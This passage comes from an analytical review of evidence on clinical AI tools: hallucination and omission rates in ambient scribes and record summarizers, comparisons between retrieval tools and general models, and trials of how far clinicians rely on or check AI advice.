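How the teams accessed OpenEvidence may also have affected their results. Feng and colleagues used its programming interface, while Vishwanath's team used the website. When Wu and colleagues tested clinical products both ways, the answers they collected by hand always scored lower, though they ran the two tests at somewhat different times. That supports the reviewer who called the NYU comparison uneven. But doctors use the website, so the website's answers are the ones that reach patients.

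The use of AI graders may also help explain why the two studies' results differ. In Feng's study, GPT-5.5 tended to favor its own answers, and its ranking of the four systems had a slight negative correlation with the doctors' ranking. Yet the AI graders generally agreed with the doctors that OpenEvidence was best, so replacing the doctors with AI graders would not have reversed the main result. The two teams also tested different versions of nearly every system. Separating these causes would require repeating both sets of questions with the same versions, access and graders, which nobody has yet done.

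### Breast cancer and endocrinology

Comparisons in single specialties are similarly split. Freudenberg and colleagues gave 20 invented breast cancer cases to ChatGPT-5 Thinking, OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed, a German retrieval tool certified as a medical device in the European Union. Specialists at seven German university hospitals rated the treatment plans without knowing which tool had produced them. They ranked ChatGPT first in 135 of 140 ratings. Its safety ratings averaged 4.4 on a five-point scale, against 2.9 for OpenEvidence and 2.6 for Prof. Valmed.

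ChatGPT's answers averaged 927 words and OpenEvidence's 322. A longer plan has more room to cover surgery, drugs and follow-up, and is also easy to recognize by its length. But all seven specialists preferred ChatGPT, and they rated it higher for safety and adherence to guidelines as well as for completeness, so length is unlikely to explain the entire gap. An earlier study had published the cases, so ChatGPT's training data might have included them.

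Freudenberg's team had to remove all citations and links to keep the ratings blind, but this took away the feature that most distinguishes a closed tool. The specialists already had the expertise to evaluate the treatment plans, while a doctor outside the specialty would depend much more on being able to open the cited guideline.

In *Benchmarking an Evidence-Grounded Clinical Intelligence Layer on the ESAP 2025 Endocrinology Examination*, Hosseinian, Shahneh and colleagues (2026) found that a closed system called Mirror clearly outperformed three general models on 120 multiple-choice questions from the Endocrine Society. Mirror has no web access and answers from a curated collection of guidelines, journal articles and major trials on hormone and metabolic disorders. It got 87.5% of the questions right, compared with 74.6% for GPT-5.2, 74.0% for GPT-5 and 69.8% for Gemini 3 Pro, although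 all three general models could search the web without limit.

On one question about diabetes in pregnancy, GPT-5.2 chose an outdated blood sugar target, although it could have searched for the current one. On the 30 questions that human test-takers found hardest, Mirror's lead over GPT-5.2 grew to 23 percentage points.

Five of the six researchers work for January AI, which makes Mirror. Mirror's collection also gives top priority to guidelines from bodies that include the Endocrine Society, which publishes the exam, so its sources matched the questions unusually well. Unlike the general models, Mirror also has several components propose answers and then selects among them. The sources may have mattered most, since the team reports that an ordinary model given hand-picked passages for each question did slightly better than Mirror.

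### Which comparisons counted hallucinations

The ratings by Feng's and Freudenberg's teams don't show which system fabricates less, because doctors can judge one answer more accurate than another without counting the false statements in either. They might rate a vague answer below one with an invented reference that nobody looked up. MedQA scores don't show which system fabricates less either, and NOHARM penalizes a hallucination only if it leads to a harmful recommendation.

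The physicians in the *Nature Medicine* study flagged hallucinations in the answers to the 100 real queries. No system had significantly more than the others, so the clear preference for general models did not extend to this measure. This does not show that the systems were equal. If one system hallucinated on 2 of the 100 questions and another on 6 different ones, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 29% of the time. To have an 80% chance of telling a 1% rate from a 2% rate, researchers would need roughly 2,300 answers from each system.

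Hosseinian's team checked only Mirror for misgrounding. A clinical reviewer examined the citations for 60 randomly chosen questions and found that every source existed, was reported accurately and supported the chosen answer. With a sample that small, the true share of questions with a bad citation could still be nearly 5%.

Mirror answered 15 of the 120 questions wrongly, so a random half should include seven or eight wrong answers, and the reviewer approved the citations for those too. Either the evidence seemed to support the wrong answers or the reviewer was lenient. In one error, Mirror advised a woman with a fracture from bone loss to stop breastfeeding, where the exam called for a more conservative approach. A doctor could have checked a sound citation and still received poor advice.

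The two kinds of product are also growing more alike. General models in several of these tests searched the web, so they were partly grounded too, and Feng compared one company's retrieval system with three others. A closed tool still differs in who chooses its sources and in whether it declines to answer when those sources don't contain the answer. These comparisons provide little evidence about the second difference. A reviewer of the NYU paper noted that the first version did not assess whether the systems deferred when they should, and a multiple-choice exam gives a system no good reason to abstain.

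Rodman told Spichak that he looks up simple evidence, such as a drug dose, in OpenEvidence and takes difficult cases to a general model for a second opinion. This fits what each product is built to do, but none of these studies tested dividing the work this way, and one of the errors reported from Wisconsin was a wrong dose.

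## Hospital use: visit notes and summaries of patient records

Of the common medical tasks in which a model writes its own sentences, writing a note on one visit and summarizing one patient's chart are the most closed, because the conversation or the chart contains everything the document should report. The full transcript of a single visit fits into the prompt, so the system doesn't need a search that could miss the right passage. The doctor who signs the note was also present at the visit.

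Hospitals already commonly use language models to work with notes and records. An *ambient scribe* records a visit, turns the speech into text and uses a language model to draft the note. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals that use record software from Epic, a large vendor, have adopted ambient AI, according to *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026). Other tools summarize a patient's whole record or answer questions about it.

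### How errors still enter

AI scribes can mishear words. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a scribe that turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care", and nebivolol, a heart drug, into a statement that the patient "reports no fun". Nobody would act on those errors, but other mishearings look normal. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe that used video as well as sound got 46 of 2,160 data points (2%) wrong in simulated medication histories. It replaced one drug in a combination pill with another real drug, and it recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies. A grader who compares a note only with the transcript will not count mishearings, because the transcript contains them too.

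Scribes also attribute facts to the wrong person. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a note from a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which the scribe listed the spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. A model may also state an inference as fact, for example by listing an ulcer as the diagnosis when the doctor had only ordered a test for one possible cause.

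Length is a further problem with whole records. *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records*, by Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, describes an assistant at Saint-Luc hospital in Brussels that receives at most 20 of the hospital's own documents, up to 50,000 characters, and the 10 most recent from other providers. It can't report anything outside that selection. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that models tend to treat confident clinical wording as true, so a summary can also repeat errors already in the chart.

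### Doctors check 12,999 sentences

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed count of errors in notes, in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They ran 18 experiments, each with 25 consultation transcripts and a different prompt or way of producing the note. The model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and most of the transcripts came from mock primary care visits. Two doctors from a pool of 50 compared every note with its transcript, sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

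Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination. The team sorted these into four types.

| Type | What the model did | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Added information that the transcript did not contain | 82 (43%) |
| Negation | Denied a clinically relevant fact | 56 (29%) |
| Contextual | Mixed up unrelated topics | 33 (17%) |
| Causality | Gave a cause that nobody had stated | 20 (10%) |

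"Fabrication" here covers any unsupported addition, including invented tests or diseases. The doctors called an error major if leaving it uncorrected could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Of the hallucinations, 84 (44%) were major. These appeared most often in the plan, the section that sets out next steps for colleagues and patients.

To find omissions, the doctors looked for clinically relevant sentences in the transcript that had no counterpart in the note. They found 1,712 among 49,590 sentences (3.45%), of which 286 (17%) were major. Asgari and colleagues emphasize that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major. But omissions were so much more frequent that there were about 64 major omissions per 100 notes, compared with 19 major hallucinations.

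The prompt made a large difference. Each number in the next table is a count over 25 notes.

| Change | Hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More specific writing rules | Major: 4 → 1 | 24 → 10 | 114 → 74 |
| Extract a list of facts first, then write | Major: 4 → 25; minor: 5 → 29 | 24 → 47 | 114 → 188 |
| Four versions of a form-filling prompt | All: 4 → 3 | 61 → 0 | 130 → 54 |

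The original prompt in the first row warned the model that every decision was "life or death". To improve it, the team replaced the warning with concrete rules, such as including every important symptom that the doctor had ruled out and writing "unknown" where the transcript gave no status for a problem.

Extracting the facts first made every kind of error more common, probably because the model then relied on its own list and carried the list's omissions and distortions into the note. That experiment produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. The overall rate of 1.47% therefore averages good and bad designs, and does not describe any product. It also appears to include 25 notes that clinicians wrote for comparison, since 18 experiments with 25 notes each make up the full 450.

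Some of the improvements could be luck. If two prompts were equally good, five major hallucinations would split 4 to 1 or 5 to 0 in favor of the new one about 19% of the time. The rise from 4 to 25 is far too large to be luck. The team also refined its prompts on the same consultations it used to score them, so the best prompts would probably do somewhat worse on new patients.

Asgari and colleagues conclude that their best prompts made fewer errors than people do. Their final form-filling prompt produced 0.12 hallucinations and 2.2 omissions per note, while an earlier study found an average of 1 error and 4 omissions in notes written by humans. But that study used different graders and rules, so the figures are hard to compare. In a fairer comparison, Asgari's team asked clinicians to write notes from the transcripts. These had slightly more hallucinations than the model's notes and fewer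 omissions, which supports a claim of rough equality on hallucination but not on completeness. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which used their initial prompts in its product.

### Scribes in real clinics, and an official audit

Taylor's team studied a scribe that 31 physicians at UC Davis used for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024. The physicians rated 356 of the drafts and reported hallucinations in 11.5% of them and omissions in 18%. Another 9.3% had "accidental inclusions", meaning real details from the visit that the scribe misattributed or should have left out. In 19 drafts (5.3%), the physician rated an error 4 or 5 on a harm scale from 0 to 5. One draft wrongly listed the patient as having diabetes, and another included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain.

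The UC Davis rate of 11.5% is a share of notes, so it can't be compared directly with Asgari's 1.47%, which is a share of sentences. Asgari's notes averaged 29 sentences and 0.42 hallucinations. If the hallucinations were spread randomly across the notes, about a third of the notes contained at least one, roughly three times the UC Davis rate.

The method of checking probably explains much of that gap. The UC Davis physicians relied on memory, typically four hours after the visit, and half of them spent less than 38 seconds on the form. They would notice a false diagnosis of diabetes more readily than a wrong duration for a cough. But they had been in the room, so they could catch mishearings, which Asgari's graders could not.

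In May 2026 the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province had chosen 20 scribes for its doctors. Each vendor had submitted notes for the same two simulated recordings, and medical evaluators had reviewed them:

- 9 of the 20 systems fabricated information, such as "no masses found" when nobody had mentioned masses.
- 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
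- 17 missed key details of the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes.

If each of the nine fabricated something in only one note, 9 of the 40 notes (22%) contained fabrications, and if each did so in both, 18 did (45%). Two recordings are too few to estimate a rate for ordinary visits, but twelve wrong drugs among approved products is a serious result. It may even understate the problem, because the vendors produced the notes on their own premises and could have run each recording several times. The province gave the accuracy of the notes 4% of the total score and a business presence in Ontario 30%, so a vendor could score zero for accuracy and still win approval. The minister responsible, Stephen Crawford, replied that medical practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with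 medical AI transcription tool* (2026).

### When a reasonable inference counts as a hallucination

Ontario's evaluators also counted blood tests and referrals that a scribe added but nobody had discussed as fabrications. Researchers at Augnito, which sells documentation software, object to such strict counting. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge the same notes twice, using 100 transcripts of real visits. The first time, it had to flag every claim that the transcript did not state explicitly, and the mean hallucination rate was 35.2%. The second time, it accepted paraphrases, equivalent drug names and inferences that a trained clinician would draw. The rate fell to 9.1%, so about three-quarters of the first rate came from the stricter definition. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%.

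Vachhani's team printed one case in full, in which a man with burning stomach pain took ibuprofen daily for his knee and Zestril for blood pressure. The strict judge wrongly flagged two phrases in his note. One was "lisinopril", which is the generic name for Zestril. The other was "nausea without emesis", although he had said that he felt sick but had not vomited.

Others are harder to dismiss. The note lists peptic ulcer disease and acid reflux as diagnoses. The doctor named neither, but ordered a test for an ulcer-causing bacterium and prescribed a drug to protect the stomach. The lenient judge accepted both diagnoses as good clinical reasoning. But a visit note also records what the doctor concluded. If she was still undecided, the note records a possibility as a diagnosis, and the next doctor may treat it as settled. The lenient judge also accepted a suggested specialist referral that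 the doctor never mentioned, which Ontario's evaluators would have counted as a fabrication.

The judge was lenient and accepted at least one unsupported claim, that the patient was "alert, in no acute distress". The reason given was that his vital signs were normal, but nobody takes or mentions them in the transcript. The note also converts "smoked for about fifteen years" into "15 pack-year history", which is correct only if he smoked one pack a day. At two packs a day the figure would be 30, which is above the usual US threshold of 20 pack-years for lung cancer screening.

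The lenient rate is therefore somewhat too low as a measure of unsupported statements, and the strict rate is far too high. The similar figures of 9.1% and 10.4% are also averages, so the judge and the annotators could have flagged different claims. A more useful evaluation would count inferred statements separately, so that a hospital could decide whether it wants a scribe that suggests diagnoses. How inferred statements are counted matters less for Asgari's results, where accepting every inferred cause as legitimate would have lowered the rate only from 1.47% to 1.3%.

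### Assistants that work from the whole record

Stanford's hospital system built ChatEHR, which lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record in a chat window. The model is instructed to use only that record and to explain when the information isn't there. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) used a second model to compare 719 summaries from the first three months of general use with the charts. The second model flagged an average of 0.73 "hallucinations" (claims absent from the record) and 1.60 "inaccuracies" (claims that contradict it) per summary. Both kinds are unsupported by the record, so the figure to compare with other studies is their sum, 2.33 per summary. Half of the summaries had at most one such claim.

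Shah's team reviewed errors from the pilot by hand. Most involved the order of events, confused lab values or vital signs, or actions credited to the wrong person. Some concerned the overall plan, as when the model took tests for a lung problem to be tests for a heart problem. In these errors, the model mostly put real information together incorrectly rather than inventing it.

A Mount Sinai preprint by Bodanki and colleagues, posted at the end of August 2026, evaluated a summarizer built into Epic's software. The tool is apparently Inpatient Insights, which AMIA's *From Flood to Focus* (2026) describes as a way to speed up chart review. An automated detector split 671 summaries into 40,452 small statements and flagged 11.79% of them. Yesil Science's headline was *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), but the 12% is a share of statements, not of patients or summaries.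 Each summary had about 60 statements, so the detector flagged about seven per summary on average, which is worse for a doctor than the headline suggests.

However, a flagged statement is not necessarily a hallucination, so a detector cannot establish Yesil Science's claim that nearly one in eight facts "was fabricated". The detector had agreed with physicians on 97% of 295 statements from five summaries, but that figure is less reassuring in light of Scout, a similar assistant at Duke University.

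In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues also used an automated judge, then hand-checked every claim in the outputs for five patients. The judge had correctly passed 170 of the 187 claims, but the chart supported 11 of the 17 it had flagged. It was therefore right about 94% of all claims, but nearly two-thirds of its flags were wrong. This can happen when most claims are true, because even a few false alarms can outnumber the real errors. In some cases the judge had missed evidence that Scout had cited correctly.

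Of the six remaining claims, two were true but lacked a proper citation. The other four relied on outdated information or put symptoms in the wrong list. That leaves 4 false claims in 187, or about 2%, compared with the 9% the judge had reported. The chart contained some related content for all six claims.

Mount Sinai's detector flagged a larger share of statements, so false alarms are less likely to account for most of its flags. If it disagreed with physicians on 3% of all statements, as it did in the five summaries, the true rate would be between about 9% and 15%, though five summaries are a small sample on which to base that assumption. ChatEHR's judge and Scout's both derive from VeriFact. If ChatEHR's judge raised false alarms as often as Scout's, the 2.33 unsupported claims per summary would fall to about 0.8, but ChatEHR's judge used a different model on different charts.

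The table puts the counts on a common basis, before any correction for false alarms.

| System | Who checked | Figure reported | Errors per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 notes, mostly mock visits | Doctors with the transcript | 1.47% of sentences | 0.42 |
| UC Davis scribe | The treating physician, from memory | 11.5% of notes | At least 0.12 |
| ChatEHR | Automated judge | 2.33 per summary | 2.33 |
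| Mount Sinai summarizer | Automated detector | 11.79% of statements | About 7 |
| Scout | Automated judge | 51 flags in 70 outputs | 0.73 |

The record assistants tend to do worse than the scribes. This may be because longer sources leave more room for error, but it could also be because the checkers were different. The Mount Sinai tool drew on an average of only 5.8% of the available notes. Hospital notes repeat one another a great deal, so this doesn't prove that the tool missed much, and finding out would require a count of omissions. When the tool summarized the same record twice, the two versions had the same meaning only 38% of the time.

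In a randomized trial of Scout, 20 clinicians completed 200 chart-review tasks, half with Scout and half without. Tasks took 38% less time with Scout. Physicians who did not know which method had produced each result rated the Scout results about as accurate as the others and more complete. The clinicians had checked Scout's answers before submitting them, so these ratings apply to the clinician and the tool together.

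### What live use reveals and what it hides

Real charts expose faults that would not appear in a laboratory test. In Brussels, the assistant left out pathology results because the hospital's software had not indexed them correctly. Clinicians also know things that are not in the record. The only hallucination they reported in the one-month pilot was a statement that the team was considering palliative care for a patient. The doctor commented that this was true, but no document mentioned it, so it was a hallucination only by the closed-domain standard.

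One reported hallucination in a month is almost no evidence of the actual rate, because clinicians report very little. They rated 5.8% of the assistant's answers during the Brussels pilot and under 1% once the whole hospital had access. One doctor rated an answer positively while noting that it had described an eye operation inaccurately. Omissions are especially likely to go unreported, because a doctor who has not read the chart can't know what the summary left out.

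Clinicians' impressions can be wrong even when researchers ask for them. In a ten-week Stanford pilot of AI-drafted discharge summaries, the researchers concluded from physicians' reports that the drafts carried minimal safety risk, according to epocrates. More than 65% of the physicians also believed the drafts saved them time, TechTarget reports, but the measured saving averaged 2.9 minutes and was not statistically significant. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found hallucinations and omissions infrequent, but it also relied on clinicians to audit their own notes.

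Systematic review of live output avoids this weakness. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) studied AI-generated and physician-written summaries in a pilot covering 100 admissions at NYU Langone. Senior physicians found more inaccuracies in the AI-generated summaries, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, although the residents who prepared the summaries had edited the AI-generated ones less.

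## Whether clinicians catch the errors that remain

A closed system that writes its own answers still makes some errors, and the last check is a reader who opens the cited passage and compares it with the answer. Showing the source can help the reader catch mistakes, as designers usually assume, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. To see which happens, researchers have given clinicians advice that is sometimes wrong and recorded how they respond.

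### Forty-six physicians and their citations

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption with CORA, a retrieval system for skin diseases. CORA searches European guidelines and a dermatology textbook up to three times, then gives the ten best passages to a language model, which must answer from those passages alone and list the ones it used. The model was Llama-4 Scout, which a hospital can run on its own computers.

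Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, with relevant sentences highlighted. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own answer. The invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

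The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Together they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

The table covers only the decisions in which either the physician or CORA was right at the start, but not both.

| Physician's judgment of the citations | Adopted CORA's correct answer | Kept own correct answer when CORA was wrong |
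|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| All decisions | 110 of 171 (64%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |

When a citation seemed to support CORA's answer, physicians who had answered differently usually switched to it, even if it was wrong. They replaced a wrong answer with CORA's right one 77% of the time, and a right answer with CORA's wrong one 65% of the time. When no citation seemed supportive, they mostly rejected CORA's answer, whether it was wrong (92%) or right (66%).

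It was still reasonable for physicians to trust answers that appeared supported, because CORA was right in 121 of the 144 disagreements in the top row. It was also right in 50 of the 75 in the middle row, where physicians usually overruled it. These counts imply that CORA was right in about 87.5% of the 736 cases, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying all its answers. By overruling CORA, they avoided 31 errors but rejected 61 correct answers.

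Chanda and colleagues call the problem "grounding miscalibration". A passage can concern the right disease and drug without establishing the answer, and its presence makes the answer look verified. They blame how the system displays citations, not the physicians' judgment of them. That is hard to accept entirely, since the physicians were asked to judge whether each passage contained enough information to support the answer. Some of the 23 cases may also have arisen because a guideline disagreed with the exam's answer key, so the passage did support an answer that the key marked wrong.

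The study had no control group. No participants reconsidered the questions without advice, saw CORA's answer without citations, or used guidelines and a search engine instead. Some of the 11.8 points may therefore come from reconsidering, and much of the rest from the model itself rather than retrieval. On the larger set from which the researchers drew the questions, retrieval raised Llama-4's accuracy by only 1.4 points. The researchers also kept only questions for which CORA classified the evidence it found as sufficient, fewer than half of the original set.

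The link between citations and reliance is also a correlation. Physicians already persuaded by CORA's answer may have judged the passages more generously. The 35% is based on 23 decisions, so the true figure could be anywhere from 17% to 53%.

In one respect, though, the test made checking easier than it is in a clinic, because the physicians had to judge every cited passage before they could continue. Most of the OpenEvidence users NBC interviewed opened links only when an answer surprised them. The misgrounding found in commercial legal tools would be at least as hard for these users to notice.

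### Wrong advice without citations

Physicians also follow wrong advice that comes without citations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the rest could consult versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three cases.

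Physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained errors in some cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only on the cases that contained them, they lowered those scores by about 28 points. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that consulting the model was optional and that about 70% of the physicians did so.

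*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial, tested a remedy with 72 physicians who used ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic-light signal that combined the assessments of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half.

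Such a signal directs the doctor's attention to the riskiest answers, but it works less well when errors are rare. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If half of the answers are wrong, as in the trial, 89% of red lights mark errors. If 2% are wrong, only 14% do, and doctors may learn to ignore the light.

### A safety check in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses a model to check clinicians' work, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Its tool, AI Consult, sends a general-purpose model the visit record and a summary of practice guidelines. The tool doesn't cite passages for clinicians to open, so its use at Penda shows how they treat a model's advice in real visits but not whether they check sources. Most users are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship.

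The first version gave feedback when a clinician asked for it. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 cases and found no unsafe advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024. They found hallucinations in 50 (3.4%), mostly misread acronyms and drug names, and harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). If 7.8% was the true rate, Penda's team had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of finding no harmful advice in 100 cases, so the two groups probably applied different standards.

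Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 (58%) appeared in clinicians' final notes. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports that a follow-up review found no patient was harmed as a result. In 118 encounters, the tool also helped clinicians remove all the risk that reviewers saw in the clinicians' first drafts. That is more than the 67 harmful recommendations that reached the final notes, but the counts don't show which mistakes were more serious.

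At least 65 of the 115 encounters with harmful advice contained no hallucination. Most of the harmful advice recommended an unsuitable drug or left out a critical possible diagnosis. The reviewers judged the guidance consistent with local guidelines in all but 14 encounters, including at least 101 of the 115 with harmful advice. A clinician who compared the advice with the guidelines might therefore have found nothing wrong.

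Penda rebuilt the tool to run in the background on GPT-4o and show a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing. In testing, clinicians began to ignore the alerts if the threshold was too low, and for a time acknowledging one alert could trigger another.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the new version over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. The benefit grew after Penda began encouraging staff to use the tool. Part of the benefit may come from more complete notes, because the tool prompts clinicians to record more and the physicians saw only the notes. Most of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

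Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomized trial of the same tool, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group.

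After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another supplied 90 and 585. Experts did rate the AI group's diagnoses, notes and treatment plans more highly.

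Experts in the trial also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the experts considered their choice unjustified in 716. At least 674 of those unjustified choices were responses to advice that the experts had not judged unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians therefore disregarded good advice more often than they followed bad advice, much as the dermatology physicians rejected 61 of CORA's correct answers.

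### A randomized trial of a closed legal tool

A trial in law compared a closed tool with an open one, which the Kenyan studies did not do, and counted the hallucinations left in the finished work. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that Daniel Schwarcz, Sam Manning and colleagues compared Vincent AI, a retrieval-based legal tool from vLex, with o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. In the trial, 127 law students completed six assignments, including a client email, a contract and an analysis of a complaint. Each student did two assignments with each tool and two without AI, in random combinations, according to Michigan Law (2025).

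The researchers found 3 hallucinations in the work students did with Vincent AI, 11 in the work they did with o1-preview and 4 in the work they did without AI, according to vLex's press release *Ready for Primetime* (2025). If every student finished every assignment, there were 254 assignments under each condition, which gives 1.2, 4.3 and 1.6 hallucinations per 100 assignments, respectively.

These counts are small. If the two tools were equally likely to leave a hallucination in the work, 14 hallucinations would split 3 to 11 or more unevenly about 6% of the time. vLex's claim that its product hallucinates "even less than human researchers" rests on a difference of one hallucination. The counts also don't show whether Vincent AI made fewer errors to begin with or made errors that were easier for students to find.

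Fewer hallucinations did not mean better work overall. On four of the six assignments, o1-preview raised quality by roughly 10% to 28% and Vincent AI by 8% to 15%. On three assignments, o1-preview also improved the legal analysis. Both tools saved time on five assignments, but the evidence that either made the work more accurate was mixed. The researchers suggested combining retrieval with reasoning, which some legal products had already begun to do.

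### How fewer errors can lead to less checking

A doctor who checks fifty answers and finds nothing wrong has less reason to check the next one. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of health professionals, found that they verified an average of 70% of the content AI drafted for them. They checked less completely when they trusted the tools more, and more completely when they had already seen errors.

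The effect on patients depends on three quantities:

uncaught errors per answer = *e* × (1 − *c* × *d*)

Here *e* is the share of answers with an error, *c* is the share of answers that the doctor checks, and *d* is the chance that checking an answer with an error reveals it. In this invented example, *d* is 75%, and a hospital replaces a system that errs in 10% of its answers with one that errs in 2%.

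| System and checking | Errors per 1,000 answers | Caught | Uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, doctors check 80% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| New system, doctors still check 80% | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| New system, doctors check 30% | 20 | 4.5 | 15.5 |
| New system, doctors check nothing | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The new system makes 20 errors for every 100 the old one made. If doctors check 80% of the old system's answers and catch three-quarters of the errors in those they check, 40 of the 100 errors get past them. If they check only 30% of the new system's answers and catch the same share, 15.5 errors get past them, which is a 61% reduction rather than 80%. If they stop checking altogether, all 20 errors get past them, which is still half as many as before.

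A smaller improvement could leave patients worse off. If the error rate fell only to 5% and clinicians did no checking, 50 errors per 1,000 answers would go uncaught, compared with 40 under the old system.

Checking less may still be sensible. With the old system, a doctor finds one error in about every 13 checks, and with the new one in about every 67. At 30 seconds a check, the time needed to find one error rises from under 7 minutes to 33. Checking 300 of every 1,000 answers instead of 800 saves a little over four hours and lets through 7.5 more errors. That may be acceptable for insurance letters, but it probably isn't for drug doses. Checking less also weakens the old objection that checking cancels the time saved, but only by accepting some errors that checking would have caught.

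It is uncertain how much less people check a program's answers when they believe it is more accurate. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, cites an experiment in which laypeople predicted the outcomes of speed dates with a program's help. They agreed with the program about 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate, and 82% when told it was 95% accurate. Tajima estimates errors by multiplying reliance by the program's error rate. By that formula, errors would fall from 30% to about 4% as the program's own error rate fell from 40% to 5%. The two declines are nearly proportional, so the loss of vigilance would hardly matter.

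Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, found a much stronger effect among 181 professional recruiters who judged job applicants' mathematical ability from their résumés. Recruiters whose program was about 85% accurate spent less time on each résumé, accepted the program's recommendation more often, and made worse decisions than those whose program was about 75% accurate. In Dell'Acqua's model, people make an effort only when the advice leaves them in enough doubt to justify it, so they can make worse decisions with a better program.

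Unlike those two experiments, a mammography experiment involved clinicians, though its AI was simulated. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with suggestions from the simulated AI. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Even very experienced radiologists rated only 45.5% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was correct. All the radiologists saw ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much of their trust came from that.

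### Evidence about patients

Better decisions on paper do not necessarily make patients healthier. In the larger Penda study by Korom and colleagues, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said in follow-up calls that they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. The randomized trial recorded 33 hospital admissions and deaths, and reviewers attributed none to the tool. But Agweyu and colleagues warn that their trial was too small to rule out rare harms, and that it would take more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such events.

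A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a tool hallucinates in 1% of visits, the clinician misses half of these errors, and one in 20 missed errors injures a patient. That would be one injury in 4,000 visits, or about one among the 4,693 patients analyzed in the AI group. Reviewers would have to recognize that one case among patients who got worse for other reasons.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used stronger measures than a review of notes. At two clinics in Nigeria, health workers wrote a care plan and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians on site examined the same patients and assessed both plans without knowing which was which, and laboratory tests provided a further check. The health workers changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients and liked the advice, but the independent examination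 was needed to judge whether the changes were right.

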